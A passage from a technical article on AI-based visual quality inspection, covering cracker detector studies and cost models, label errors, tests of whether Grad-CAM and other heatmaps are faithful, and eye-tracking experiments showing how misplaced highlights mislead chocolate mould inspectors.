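Random positions were a much bigger obstacle in the Amazon test. PatchCore had an AUROC of 54.7%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Its score was also low because it had at most three reference pictures of each product, compared with hundreds of pictures of fault-free items per object in VisA. A supervised model, trained on tens of thousands of labelled pictures, reached an AUROC of 94.3% on the same goods. With plenty of labelled faults, a model can learn what damage looks like across many products and positions. Even so, at a false alarm rate of 1%, this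 model caught only 59% of the faulty items, compared with 98% for the AI in the chocolate example.

### Two studies of crackers on a belt

Two 2026 studies from the Politecnico di Torino in Italy tested supervised detectors on crackers. The journal paper by Piovano and colleagues, which proposes throughput efficiency, compares YOLOv5, YOLOv8, YOLOv11 and Faster R-CNN. The conference paper, *Automated quality control by AI-driven visual inspection techniques* (Piovano, Verna and colleagues, 2026), covers only YOLOv8.

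Each study started with 658 pictures and used 537 for training, 81 for validation and 40 for testing. The journal study used a public data set that originally had only two classes, normal and cracked. The researchers checked its labels by hand and added a third class, over-baked, as a stand-in for a safety fault, because heavy browning can accompany acrylamide, an undesirable compound that forms during baking. They caution that this class does not measure food safety directly.

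Normal crackers have boxes too, so each box surrounds a whole cracker rather than a crack. Finding a cracker on a belt is fairly easy, which helps explain the high mAP scores, but classifying it is harder.

To imitate a shaking belt, a misaligned camera and a dirty lens, the researchers made a second version of the data with pictures skewed by up to 10 degrees and blurred, which enlarged the training set to 924 pictures. The scores hardly changed, but the researchers distorted mainly the training pictures, and the test set stayed comparable. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector trained on clean pictures would work with a fogged lens. The journal paper says that the comparison is not a pure test of robustness.

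These are its results for the distorted version, averaged over three training runs. The costs are per batch.

| Model | mAP@50 | mAP@50–95 | Time per picture | Cost, mass producer | Cost, small producer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 14.6 ms | €2,698 | €871 |
| YOLOv5 | 0.971 | 0.947 | 27.4 ms | €3,214 | €977 |
| YOLOv8 | 0.971 | 0.945 | 24.8 ms | €2,810 | €866 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.868 | 0.701 | 27.6 ms | €3,894 | €1,200 |

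The total cost of quality adds up four kinds of loss:

cost = rejected sound crackers × scrap cost + missed cracked ones × *c_Q* + missed over-baked ones × *c_S* + lost hours × cost of an hour's downtime

For the mass producer, scrapping a cracker costs 1 cent, missing a cracked one costs 10 cents, missing an over-baked one costs €1, and an hour of downtime costs €1,000. The line needs 50 pictures processed a second, and YOLOv8 processes about 40. A batch of 100,000 crackers therefore takes eight minutes longer, which costs about €133. YOLOv11 is fast enough to avoid this delay and has the lowest total cost.

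The other two scenarios have slower lines and make some errors more expensive. YOLOv8 was the cheapest in both, although it had the lowest mAP@50–95 of the three YOLO models. For a premium brand, where a missed over-baked cracker costs €5, its total came to €3,446, and YOLOv11's was slightly higher. YOLOv5 scored best on the undistorted pictures but was third in both scenarios for which the table gives costs, mostly because it missed more over-baked crackers. The mAP differences between the YOLO models were small compared with the variation between training runs, so they were a weak basis for choosing a model.

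The ranking by cost depends on assumptions too. The researchers chose the prices as plausible weights rather than taking them from a plant's accounts. YOLOv11 passed 26% of over-baked crackers as normal, and each miss costs €1, so the cost for the mass producer also implies that roughly a tenth of the crackers were over-baked. If only one cracker in a thousand were over-baked, YOLOv8 would miss about 26 in a batch, at a cost of €26. Its slowness would still cost €133, so speed would matter far more than the ability to recognise over-baking.

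The mAP scores also don't reflect this weakness. In the conference study, YOLOv8 had an mAP@50 above 0.97 and recognised every cracked cracker, but it passed 20% of the over-baked ones as normal. In the distorted version, it passed 23%, and the number of sound crackers it rejected rose from four to eight. In the journal study, the YOLO models passed 26% to 29% of the over-baked crackers as normal, and Faster R-CNN passed 35%. An appendix table for one of the three runs gives the YOLO models a recall of 86% to 90% for over-baked crackers, which suggests that the miss rate depends heavily on the run and on how misses are counted.

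If the 40 test pictures have the same mix as the training pictures, they contain only about 17 over-baked crackers, and the rise from 20% to 23% is a difference of less than one cracker. A detector that misses 4 out of 17 could plausibly have a true miss rate anywhere between about 7% and 50%.

A stricter threshold for over-baking might reduce the misses, and Piovano and colleagues mention threshold tuning as one remedy. With the mass producer's prices, the rule for doubtful bars is to reject a cracker when its chance of being over-baked exceeds about 1%. Setting each model's threshold that way would increase scrap and could change the ranking again.

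### Wrong labels and too few faults

A supervised detector learns from its labellers, including their mistakes. *Improving Manufacturing Applications of Machine Learning by Understanding Defect Classification* (Blondheim, 2021), a paper on metal casting, cites studies in which inspectors missed 20% to 50% of defects. Pass-or-fail limits cause a related problem. If the largest acceptable pore is 2.0 mm, a casting with a 1.9 mm pore is labelled "acceptable" and one with a 2.1 mm pore is labelled "scrap", so the model gets opposite labels for castings that look almost the same.

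Browning is gradual, and the researchers assigned the over-baked class themselves. Some of the 20% to 29% of over-baked crackers that the YOLO models passed as normal could be borderline cases that another labeller would also have called normal.

Wrong labels in the test set can give a worse detector a higher score. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pieces are faulty, but the inspector who labelled them overlooked 20. A perfect detector flags all 100, but 20 of those count as false alarms, so its measured precision is 80%. A detector that repeats the inspector's mistakes flags only 80 pieces and scores 100% for both precision and recall, even though it misses a fifth of the faults.

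Höfer and colleagues had three people label each picture and took the majority verdict. If each person independently missed 20% of the faults, the majority would miss about 10%. But majority voting helps little when the picture doesn't show the fault clearly. In one of their examples, a stripe on a CD case could be a crack or a reflection. In another, a detergent pack looks intact, and only the powder beside it shows that it has leaked.

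Anomaly detectors need no fault labels, but their training pictures must show only sound products. Chen (2026) reports that ordinary anomaly detectors get much worse as more faulty pictures slip into the training set. In PatchCore, a crack that gets into the memory bank becomes an example of a sound surface, so similar cracks later get low scores. Höfer and colleagues traced some of their misses to reference pictures that contained faults. At a fault rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 bars has a 63% chance of containing at least one faulty bar, so someone has to check the training pictures carefully.

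Faults are also scarce, which mainly hurts supervised detectors. When Höfer and colleagues cut the share of faulty items in the training set to 1%, the AUROC of their supervised approach fell from 94.3% to 74.4%. The cracker training images showed 1,657 normal crackers, 361 cracked ones and 233 over-baked ones. The distorted copies raised the number of over-baked crackers to 396, but the other classes grew too, so over-baked crackers still made up about 10% of the total. A skewed copy of an over-baked cracker also has much the same browning as the original, so the model learns little from it about other degrees of over-baking.

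### What happens outside the picture

A test on stored images covers only the faults that someone photographed. The VisA image set has seven types of fault for each kind of macaroni, so even a perfect score on it doesn't show whether a detector would find other types. Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* that public image sets typically come from controlled laboratories and show artificial defects. They also report that new methods often do much worse in production or need impractical amounts of computing power.

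Stored images also don't reflect later changes in the plant. Near an oven, condensation and dirt can build up on the camera window over months, gradually changing the images in ways that an earlier test set doesn't include.

Tests on stored images also leave out the machinery that removes the product. If the line applies a result to the neighbouring cavity, it throws away a sound wafer and ships the faulty one, even though the detector was right. The speeds in the cracker studies cover only the software, and the journal study measured them on a graphics processor not chosen to match any particular factory device. Where a worker makes the final decision, the outcome also depends on whether the worker accepts the detector's advice, which stored images cannot show.

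Piovano and colleagues recommend a period of shadow-mode testing before a plant lets a model reject anything. The model classifies real products on the line, and the plant compares its results with those of the existing inspection. This tests the model with the plant's own camera, lighting and current products. But if the existing inspection relies on a person who misses a fifth of the faults, some of the model's apparent false alarms will be real faults, so someone has to examine the disputed items.

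## Tests of whether highlights show what the AI used

A shadow-mode trial measures whether a model's verdicts are right, but not whether its highlights mark the areas that led to those verdicts. PatchCore's verdict comes directly from its map of patch scores, but many classifiers need separate software to produce a heatmap afterwards. That software can highlight the wrong areas even when the classifier's verdict is right.

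### How software computes a heatmap

Grad-CAM, a common method for image classifiers, uses the network's feature maps. A feature map is a small grid of numbers that records how strongly a learned pattern, such as a thin bright line, appears in each part of the picture. The method has five steps:

1. The network processes the picture. The software keeps the feature maps A^k from a late layer and the score y for the verdict, such as "faulty".
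2. For each cell of each map, the software calculates how much y would change if that cell's value rose slightly. This is the gradient.
3. It averages the gradients over all Z cells of a map, which gives one weight per map.
4. It multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and sets negative totals to zero.
5. It enlarges the result to the size of the picture and rescales it from 0 to 1 for colouring.

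In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are:

α_k = (1/Z) · Σ over cells (i, j) of ∂y/∂A^k_ij

heatmap = max(0, Σ over k of α_k · A^k)

The late maps are coarse, and in some common networks one cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. On the chocolate mould pictures, that is fine enough to pick out a bar but not to outline a fault of 20 by 20 pixels.

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) ignores the inside of the network. It hides random parts of the picture and records the score each time. If a hair causes the verdict "faulty", the score stays high whenever the hair remains visible, so the pixels around it collect the most credit. With M_i for the i-th random mask and f for the classifier's score:

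importance = (1/N) · Σ over i of f(picture × M_i) · M_i

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, used 4,000 masks per picture for RISE. Software that evaluates 54 pictures a second, like the software at Loacker, would need about 74 seconds to explain one picture this way. RISE therefore suits checks away from the line better than live display.

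### Wrong verdict, wrong reason or wrong heatmap

If a mould has a hair on one bar but the screen highlights a defect-free bar instead, at least three failures could be the cause.

The classifier can overlook a hair and react to a harmless reflection, or flag a mould that has no fault. The colouring can make such an error look convincing, because software often gives the highest value in each heatmap the strongest colour, however small that value is. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, recommend using one colour scale for all pictures, so that weak evidence looks weak.

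The classifier may also be right for the wrong reason. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. If most training pictures of faulty bars came from one shift with a different lamp, a network could learn to recognise the lamp instead of the fault. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that test pictures often contain the same misleading cues as the training pictures, so accuracy stays high even when the network relies on them.

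Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, tested a simple anomaly detector on the MVTec AD inspection images. It compared each picture, pixel by pixel, with pictures of sound items. Heatmaps showed that it reacted mostly to the real defects but also to fine detail in the background. When the researchers switched to image-shrinking software that smooths pictures properly, misses rose from 4% to 26%, although the picture quality had improved. PatchCore, another detector, also got noticeably worse. The heatmaps were useful here because they revealed a weakness that the test score had hidden.

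Finally, the classifier may have used the hair even though the heatmap highlights something else. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, proved that Grad-CAM can highlight areas a classifier did not use. They built a network in which the bottom 24% of the picture could not affect the verdict, and Grad-CAM still highlighted objects there.

The cause is the averaging in step 3. For example, a feature map might have two cells, with values of 4 on the left and 6 on the right. The network uses only the left cell, so the gradients are 1 and 0, and the map's weight is their average, 0.5. Grad-CAM then gives the left cell 2 and the right cell 3, so the strongest colour lands on the cell the network ignored. A variant called HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient, which gives 4 and 0.

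A worker can't tell whether the network used the wrong evidence or the heatmap highlighted the wrong area. A developer can check by blanking out the highlighted area and running the classifier again. If the score drops sharply, the network used that area. If the score barely changes but drops when the developer blanks out the hair instead, the heatmap was wrong. If neither change lowers the score, the network may have had two pieces of evidence, either of which was enough.

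### Removing the highlighted pixels

The deletion test applies the same idea to the whole heatmap. The software ranks all pixels from most to least highlighted, removes the top 5%, records the score for the original verdict, and continues in steps of 5% until nothing is left. The result is the area under the curve of scores:

deletion score = ∫ from 0 to 1 of P(original verdict | picture without its top share f of pixels) df

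A low deletion score means that the heatmap is faithful, because removing the pixels it marked quickly lowered the classifier's score. The deletion score is 0.1 if the classifier's score falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 while the first fifth of the pixels is removed, and 0.5 if it falls evenly as the whole picture is removed.

Any classifier loses confidence as an image loses pixels, so the drop in confidence after removing the highlighted pixels means little without a comparison. The usual comparison is to remove pixels in random order. If removing the highlighted pixels first lowers confidence no faster than random removal, the viewer can't learn from the heatmap what the classifier used.

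The result also depends on what replaces the removed pixels. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested heatmaps for a network that classifies breast scans. When black patches replaced the removed pixels, the best method scored 0.346, nearly the same as random removal at 0.355. When the network left the removed patches out of its calculations entirely, the best methods scored 0.336 and random removal 0.512. The black was darker than anything in the test scans, so the patched images were unlike any the network had learned from.

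The AI could classify a black patch on white chocolate as a foreign object, which would keep the "faulty" score high. Where the layout is fixed, a plant could instead paste in the same area from a picture of a fault-free mould.

### An audit of four networks

Jia and colleagues ran deletion tests on a public collection of semiconductor wafer maps. Each map shows which chips on a silicon disc failed, and 172,950 of the maps are labelled with one of nine classes, such as a scratch or a ring of failures. They kept all wafers from each production lot in the same part of the data, so that a network couldn't score well by recognising the lot.

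The researchers trained four networks. ResNet18 and DenseNet121 are convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters. Swin-Tiny and ViT-Tiny are transformers, which divide it into patches and use weights for how much each patch matters to the others. They used Grad-CAM to explain the decisions of the first three networks. For ViT-Tiny, they used Attention Rollout, which multiplies the weights through all twelve layers to estimate how much each patch influenced the decision.

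The accuracies below are averages over three training runs. The deletion scores, for which lower is better, come from one run per network and 198 test maps. "Blanked" means the software set removed pixels to zero, the value for the area outside the wafer.

| Network | Balanced accuracy | Own heatmap, blanked | Random order, blanked | RISE, blanked | Own heatmap, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
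| ResNet18 | 90.1% | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121 | 90.1% | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| Swin-Tiny | 82.2% | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ViT-Tiny | 79.9% | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |

The heatmaps of the two most accurate networks were about as informative as a random order of pixels. ResNet18's heatmap had nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for every class of fault. Removing the 10% of pixels it marked most strongly lowered the network's confidence by only 0.05, compared with 0.49 for ViT-Tiny.

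A heatmap can be stable and still fail to show what the model used. DenseNet121's heatmaps changed least when the researchers slightly rotated or shifted them, but its deletion score was the worst. A plant that checked only for stability would have preferred DenseNet121.

The researchers' explanation is that a heatmap is more faithful when its method reads the quantities the network itself uses to classify. In a control that supports this, applying Grad-CAM to ViT-Tiny raised the deletion score to 0.492, no better than random. The gap also remained when they used only maps that all four networks had classified correctly, so ViT-Tiny's lower accuracy doesn't explain it.

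In the blurred column, where the software blurred pixels instead of blanking them, ViT-Tiny fell from first place to third, which weakens any general ranking. Blurring a small cluster of failed chips may leave enough of it for the network to recognise. RISE also has an advantage in the blanked test, because it finds important pixels by blanking them.

The ranking changed again on MVTec AD, whose photographs are more like those from a food line. Of the networks' own heatmaps, Grad-CAM on ResNet18 had the best deletion score (0.413) and Attention Rollout on ViT-Tiny had the worst (0.770). RISE scored between 0.656 and 0.938, so the classifiers often stayed confident with much of the picture removed. Perhaps they classified the blanked areas as defects.

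ViT-Tiny's heatmaps nevertheless overlapped most with the real defects, with an IoU of 0.24 against 0.10 to 0.14 for the others. All the values are low partly because the researchers counted about half of each picture as highlighted. Faithfulness and overlap are therefore separate qualities. Faithfulness matters to a developer checking whether the network decided for the wrong reason, while a worker looking for a crack needs the heatmap to mark it.

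### Thirteen methods on barley kernels

Tětková and colleagues, from the Technical University of Denmark and the instrument maker FOSS, studied the same problem in food. They trained one network to recognise barley kernels with pink fusarium, a fungal infection that can produce a toxin, and another to recognise skinned kernels, which have lost part of their husk. Both were about 96% accurate on test sets in which half the kernels were damaged.

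The researchers then applied 13 explanation methods to each network and compared them, along with an average of all 13, on 12 measures. These included deletion tests, stability when the picture changed slightly, and agreement with areas an expert had marked. One version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels, ranked first for both kinds of damage. Another version, with different rules for dividing the score, ranked 13th of 14 for skinned kernels. Occlusion, which slides a small cover over the picture, ranked third for skinned kernels and 12th for fusarium.

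Because every method explained the same network, the differences came from the methods and their settings. In an article by DTU Compute, the university's computing department, Tětková says that ten explanation methods would give ten different results on grain. The department adds that heatmaps often marked both correct and incorrect areas. Averaging the methods was usually safer than picking one at random, but the average ranked only ninth for fusarium and seventh for skinned kernels.

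The expert's markings were also an imperfect standard. The researchers tested them like heatmaps, by removing the marked pixels. On a scale where 1 means that the network's score collapsed at once, the markings reached 0.50 for skinned kernels but only 0.18 for fusarium. Infected kernels often look unhealthy all over, so the network may have relied on signs that the expert did not mark. One person made all the markings, and only on kernels with obvious damage.

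### How rarely food studies test their heatmaps

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Interpretation of Food Models* (Arrighi, Zullich and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 200 studies. For neural networks that work on images, the studies used Grad-CAM almost exclusively, and few studies used more than one explanation method. The reviewers don't count the studies that tested their heatmaps, but they report an overall "lack of formal evaluation of explanations".

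Many of the reviewed studies present a Grad-CAM heatmap as confirmation that the network uses the right features, but this is weak evidence without a deletion test. A heatmap may highlight the diseased part of a leaf only because the leaf fills the middle of the picture, and one that highlights the background may reflect an error in Grad-CAM rather than in the network. Arrighi and colleagues recommend treating heatmaps as a diagnostic aid, pairing Grad-CAM with a method that alters the picture, and reporting the settings.

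### What to measure before staff see highlights

The rankings in these studies changed with the network, the product and the type of damage, so a plant has to test its own combination of classifier, heatmap method and colour scale on pictures from its own line. Four measurements cover the failures described above:

- How often the highlight lies on the real fault, among faulty items that the AI correctly flags. The plant should count this separately for each type of fault. As with misses, supporting a rate below 1% takes 299 such items without a single misplaced highlight.
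- How far the score falls when the software removes the highlighted area, compared with equally large areas in random places. The plant should use at least two kinds of replacement, such as a blur and a patch from a sound item.
- Whether the verdict changes to "sound" when a patch from a sound item covers the real fault. If it doesn't, the classifier may be right for a wrong reason.
- What the screen shows for sound items and false alarms, where a strong colour would lend weight to a wrong verdict.

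The plant should repeat the tests after any change to the lamps, the camera, the model or the software that resizes the pictures. Even if the AI's verdicts are good, a misplaced highlight can draw a worker's attention away from the real fault. The chocolate mould experiments measured this effect.

If the highlights fail these tests, the plant can show the verdict alone. When the bars appear in known positions in the image, it can also crop out each bar, classify it separately, and draw a box around any that the classifier rejects, without using a heatmap.

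## The chocolate mould experiments

A misplaced highlight does damage only if it changes what a person does. Müller and colleagues measured whether this happens in two laboratory experiments, tracking people's eyes as they checked pictures of chocolate moulds with the help of an AI. They released a preprint in 2023 and published the peer-reviewed version in 2024.

The AI was simulated. The researchers wrote its verdicts in advance and placed its highlights by hand, because they needed a known number of each type of error and a real classifier would have made errors unpredictably. The experiments can therefore show what happens when a highlight is in the wrong place, but not how often real software misplaces highlights.

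### The task

Thirty people aged 18 to 43 from the university's volunteer pool took part in the first experiment for course credit or €8 an hour. They had to discard faulty moulds and pass sound ones as quickly as possible.

Before each mould, the participant saw a message in German for a second and a half. According to the message, machine learning had found the chocolate either faulty or okay. The picture of the mould then appeared, and the participant had five seconds to press one key for "faulty" or another for "okay". A faulty mould contained exactly one small fault.

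Each participant did one block of trials with only the AI's verdict and another in which a red box of 80 by 80 pixels also appeared on the mould whenever the verdict was "faulty". Half the participants started with the boxes and half without. Each trial in one block was matched to a trial in the other with the same fault in the same place, so the two differed only in the box. The researchers didn't tell the participants how reliable the AI was.

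They mixed five kinds of AI outcome in random order:

| Outcome | Mould | Verdict | Red box | Trials per block, Experiment 1 | Trials per block, Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | Faulty | Faulty | On the fault | 42 | 70 |
| Misplaced highlight | Faulty | Faulty | On a sound bar | 9 | 15 |
| Miss | Faulty | Okay | None | 9 | 15 |
| Correct rejection | Sound | Okay | None | 21 | 35 |
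| False alarm | Sound | Faulty | On a sound bar | 9 | 15 |

Müller and colleagues rated the AI as 70% reliable, counting misplaced highlights as errors. Its verdicts were right 80% of the time, because every misplaced highlight came with a correct verdict. In the block without highlights, the "misplaced highlight" trials looked the same as correct detections. They have that label only because they correspond to trials in the other block where the highlight was misplaced.

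The first experiment had two weaknesses. The photographed mould was unevenly lit and the six types of fault differed greatly in visibility, so some faults were obvious and others barely visible. Participants also did three blocks without AI help for an unrelated student project, which may have trained them to rely on themselves.

For Experiment 2, the researchers recruited 30 new people and made the task harder and more uniform. They copied one bar into all 81 positions, which removed the differences in lighting, and used only fractures, the fault that people had overlooked most often. They dropped the blocks without AI and the option to call up a picture of the intact mould for comparison. They replaced four participants because one had judged the AI instead of the chocolate, one had fallen asleep, and two could not see the fractures.

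### Errors with and without boxes

The table gives the share of trials that ended in a wrong decision, and the average response time in Experiment 2.

| Outcome | Exp. 1, verdict only | Exp. 1, with boxes | Exp. 2, verdict only | Exp. 2, with boxes | Time, Exp. 2, verdict only | Time, Exp. 2, with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | 19.3% | 5.0% | 32.7% | 1.9% | 3.2 s | 1.2 s |
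| Misplaced highlight | 17.2% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 54.1% | 3.1 s | 2.9 s |
| Miss | 23.3% | 25.9% | 43.1% | 50.9% | 3.2 s | 3.0 s |
| Correct rejection | 1.9% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 3.7 s | 3.5 s |
| False alarm | 7.9% | 8.1% | 9.5% | 6.7% | 4.1 s | 3.1 s |

A correctly placed box almost eliminated errors on fractures and saved two seconds per mould. A misplaced box nearly doubled the errors, and people passed more than half of the faulty moulds even though the AI had correctly classified them as faulty. In both experiments, these were the only statistically significant effects of the boxes on the error rate.

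Over all trials, the boxes lowered the error rate from 14.3% to 8.7% in Experiment 1 and from 24.3% to 12.5% in Experiment 2. This gain depended on correct detections being the most common outcome. When Müller and colleagues weighted the five outcomes equally, the average error rates with and without boxes were almost the same (23.2% and 23.5% in Experiment 2).

The researchers did not compare their participants with the AI working alone, but the trial numbers allow it. These are the expected errors per block in Experiment 2, which had 100 faulty and 50 sound moulds:

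| Who decides | Faulty moulds passed | Sound moulds rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alone | 15 | 15 |
| A person who sees the verdict | 34 | 2.4 |
| A person who sees the verdict and the box | 17 | 1.8 |

When people saw only the AI's verdict, they overruled it so often on faulty moulds that they let through more than twice as many as the AI would have. When they also saw boxes, they did almost as well as the AI on faulty moulds and wrongly rejected about 13 fewer sound ones. At these rates, letting the AI reject moulds on its own would save money only if a missed fault cost more than about six times as much as a wasted mould.

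### What people did when the box was misplaced

People who saw a box on a bar with no defect checked that bar, found nothing wrong, and searched the rest of the mould less than they would have without a box. Many then concluded that the AI had raised a false alarm. In a conference summary of the work, *How does correct and incorrect explainable artificial intelligence affect visual search?*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld describe participants as checking the AI's specific suggestion without thoroughly considering alternatives.

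The eye tracking supports this account. In Experiment 2, participants with a misplaced box spent 1.6 seconds looking at the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds when they had seen only the verdict. If a look takes about a quarter of a second, that is six or seven looks instead of ten, for 80 other bars. The share of trials in which their gaze reached the fault fell from 74.9% to 53.6%, a drop of 21 percentage points, close to the 25-point rise in errors. In Experiment 1, the time on the rest of the mould fell from 1.2 to 0.7 seconds. The share of trials with a look at the fault fell from 85.8% to 75.5%, a drop that was only just significant, while errors rose by 10 points.

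Response times alone would not have revealed any of this, because the participants spent about as much extra time looking at the empty box as they saved on the rest of the mould. A plant that logs only how fast its inspectors decide would miss it. Eye tracking remains uncommon in such research. *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), a pilot study with radiologists, notes that few researchers have measured how marks on an image change the way people search it.

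The five-second limit doesn't explain the errors either. With misplaced boxes, people answered after 2.9 seconds on average and left two seconds unused.

In these trials, the participants would have done better to accept the AI's verdict without checking. The AI correctly judged the mould faulty, but the participants were sceptical enough to check its evidence, and when the evidence was bad they rejected the verdict as well. Müller and colleagues compare this with a picture of a dog in which the highlight lies on the grass. People would think something was wrong with the AI or its highlight, not that the animal wasn't a dog.

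Müller and colleagues offer two reasons why the participants reacted differently to chocolate. People may not know that software can give a wrong explanation for a correct verdict, in which case training could help. Or the participants may have been saving effort. A dog is visible at a glance, but ruling out a fracture means searching 80 more bars, so it was easier to judge the verdict by the one piece of evidence on display. In that case, a plant would do better to change the display, or to leave out highlights where they are unreliable, than to train its staff.

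Stopping the search after an empty highlight was a poor choice in this experiment. False alarms and misplaced highlights were equally common, so an empty highlight meant an even chance of a fault somewhere else. The odds can be very different on a real line. In the earlier calculation for 100,000 bars, the AI correctly flagged 98 faulty bars and raised 999 false alarms. If 5% of the highlights on real faults were misplaced, only about one in 200 bars with an empty highlight would have a fault elsewhere. Staff who saw that pattern every day would have good reason to stop searching after an empty highlight, and they would pass the rare faulty bar with a misplaced highlight almost every time.

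With boxes available, people made errors about as often when a box was misplaced (54.1%) as when the AI missed the fault (50.9%). Without boxes, they made fewer errors when the AI correctly said "faulty" (29.3%) than when it wrongly said "okay" (43.1%). A misplaced box therefore cancelled the help that the correct verdict would have given.

Error rates on misplaced highlights also differed greatly between people, covering almost the whole range from 0% to 100% in Experiment 2. People who often pressed "okay" did so quickly. Very few people skipped the search entirely, and search time varied gradually, without a clear divide between careful and careless inspectors. A plant therefore could not solve the problem by identifying a few bad inspectors.

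When the AI correctly said "okay", people agreed 0.2 to 0.3 seconds faster in the block with boxes, although these moulds had no box and the screen looked the same in both blocks. Müller and colleagues suggest that the missing box reassured people, because they knew the system could have shown one. Such reassurance should make people more likely to accept a faulty mould when the AI misses the fault. Errors on misses did rise by 7.8 points in Experiment 2, but the difference could be chance, and people looked at the fault just as often.

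### Why false alarms did little harm

In earlier research on visual aids, false alarms were often the most damaging errors because people accepted the marked object as a target. In the chocolate experiments, a box on a sound mould did not increase wrong rejections, and in Experiment 2 it made people a second faster.

Müller and colleagues attribute this to the task, in which defects were hard to locate but easy to identify. When a box appeared on a defect-free bar, one look was enough to see that nothing was there.

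Luggage screening and terrain search are difficult for a different reason. In an X-ray image of a bag, harmless objects can resemble weapons, and in terrain, a tree can look like a person. When a frame marks such an object, the viewer finds it easily but still has to judge whether it is a weapon or a person, and the frame itself is a reason to suspect that it is.

Results from luggage screening fit this explanation. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) asked 30 certified airport screeners and 31 students to find guns and knives in 265 X-ray images, half of which contained one. Half of each group could use a system that marked suspicious objects with a red frame. The system never missed a weapon, but it sometimes raised false alarms or framed the wrong object. The average scores imply that screeners rejected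 about 9% of harmless bags with the system and 6% without it, while students rejected about 15% and 11%. The paper's discussion describes this change as a fall in false reports, but the scores imply a rise. False reports did not rise in this way in the chocolate mould experiments.

The comparison isn't exact, because the luggage study tested the system against no help, while the chocolate experiments tested the effect of adding a box to the AI's verdict. Even without a box, false "faulty" verdicts did some harm. Chocolate inspectors wrongly rejected 9.5% of the sound moulds that the AI had called faulty and 2.8% of those it had called okay.

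A later luggage study directly tested whether the marked object's appearance matters. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2020), in *Some cues are more equal than others*, varied how closely the object in a false alarm resembled a prohibited item, and found that this affected both participants' performance and their readiness to follow the system. Their summary is inconsistent about whether a close resemblance helped or hurt, so it supports only the general point that appearance matters.

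In *Display signaling in augmented reality*, Yeh and Wickens (2001) tested 16 military personnel on a terrain search task and found that marks on the display helped them detect expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. The misplaced boxes had a similar effect in the chocolate task. An easy identification task seems to protect people from false alarms, but not from missing a fault outside the box.

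The best support for the argument comes from the chocolate data. In Experiment 2, people recognised 98% of the fractures that a box marked, and they still passed 93% of sound moulds when a box marked a bar on them. They could evidently tell a cracked bar from a sound one if they knew where to look.

### Fractures were harder to spot than nuts

If the structured layout decided how hard the task was, all faults in the same mould should be about equally easy. They were not. Experiment 1 produced these averages for the six types of fault:

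| Fault | Wrong decisions | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Air bubbles | 4.1% | 1.1 s |
| Nut fragments | 4.1% | 1.1 s |
| Hair | 18.5% | 1.6 s |
| Scratches | 29.3% | 1.8 s |
| Imprints | 31.9% | 1.8 s |
| Fractures | 45.3% | 2.2 s |

People overlooked eleven times as many fractures as nut fragments, although both were about the same size and lay in the same rows of bars. The layout made the faults easy to judge, but finding them depended on how strongly they stood out from the chocolate. A tidy mould layout therefore doesn't guarantee that a plant's inspectors will find the faults.

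These differences don't refute the localisation argument, since a faint fracture is hard to find but may still be easy to judge. But they raise the question of what "finding" involves. A person has to look at the right bar and then notice the deviation there. The argument would be simplest if only the first step were difficult.

Participants sometimes looked at a fault and still passed the mould. When the AI missed a fracture in the block with boxes in Experiment 2, participants' gaze reached the fault in 68.4% of trials, yet they passed the mould in 50.9%. Even if they passed it in every trial in which their gaze never reached the fault (31.6%), they must also have passed it in another 19.3% of trials despite looking at the fault. That is at least 28% of the trials in which they looked at it (19.3 / 68.4).

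This estimate has a weakness, because the researchers counted a look at the fault whenever the gaze fell within a 100 by 100 pixel area around it. That area is 25 times the size of the fault and nearly three bars wide, so some of these looks may have been at a neighbouring bar. Even then, the fracture was close to the centre of vision, where people see most sharply.

The remaining possibility is that people noticed the fracture and decided that it was acceptable. That is unlikely, because every bar was an identical copy and the recognition rate inside correct boxes was 98%. The errors probably arose because people did not notice the fracture. Judging a fault was easy in these moulds, but a box still gave people a reason to look more closely at a bar, as well as showing them where to look.

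Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, later reviewed 68 user studies and came to a similar view of highlights in general. Highlights rarely helped people classify an image, and they seemed of limited use unless the main question was where something is, as in a study where a certain type of highlight helped experienced chess players choose their moves. The review's support for the chocolate findings is indirect, because it excluded studies of target detection, the ones most like the chocolate task, on the grounds that their designs mixed the benefit of the highlight with that of the AI itself.

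### When boxes do more harm than good

A plant that knows how often its highlights are misplaced can estimate whether showing them is worthwhile. Let m be the share of misplaced boxes among the faulty moulds that the AI correctly flags. With the error rates from Experiment 2, the expected share of wrong decisions on these moulds is

with boxes: 1.9% · (1 − m) + 54.1% · m

verdict only: 32.7% · (1 − m) + 29.3% · m

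Each correct box saves 32.7 − 1.9 = 30.8 points, and each misplaced box costs 54.1 − 29.3 = 24.8 points. The two balance when 30.8 · (1 − m) = 24.8 · m, so

m = 30.8 / (30.8 + 24.8) ≈ 0.55

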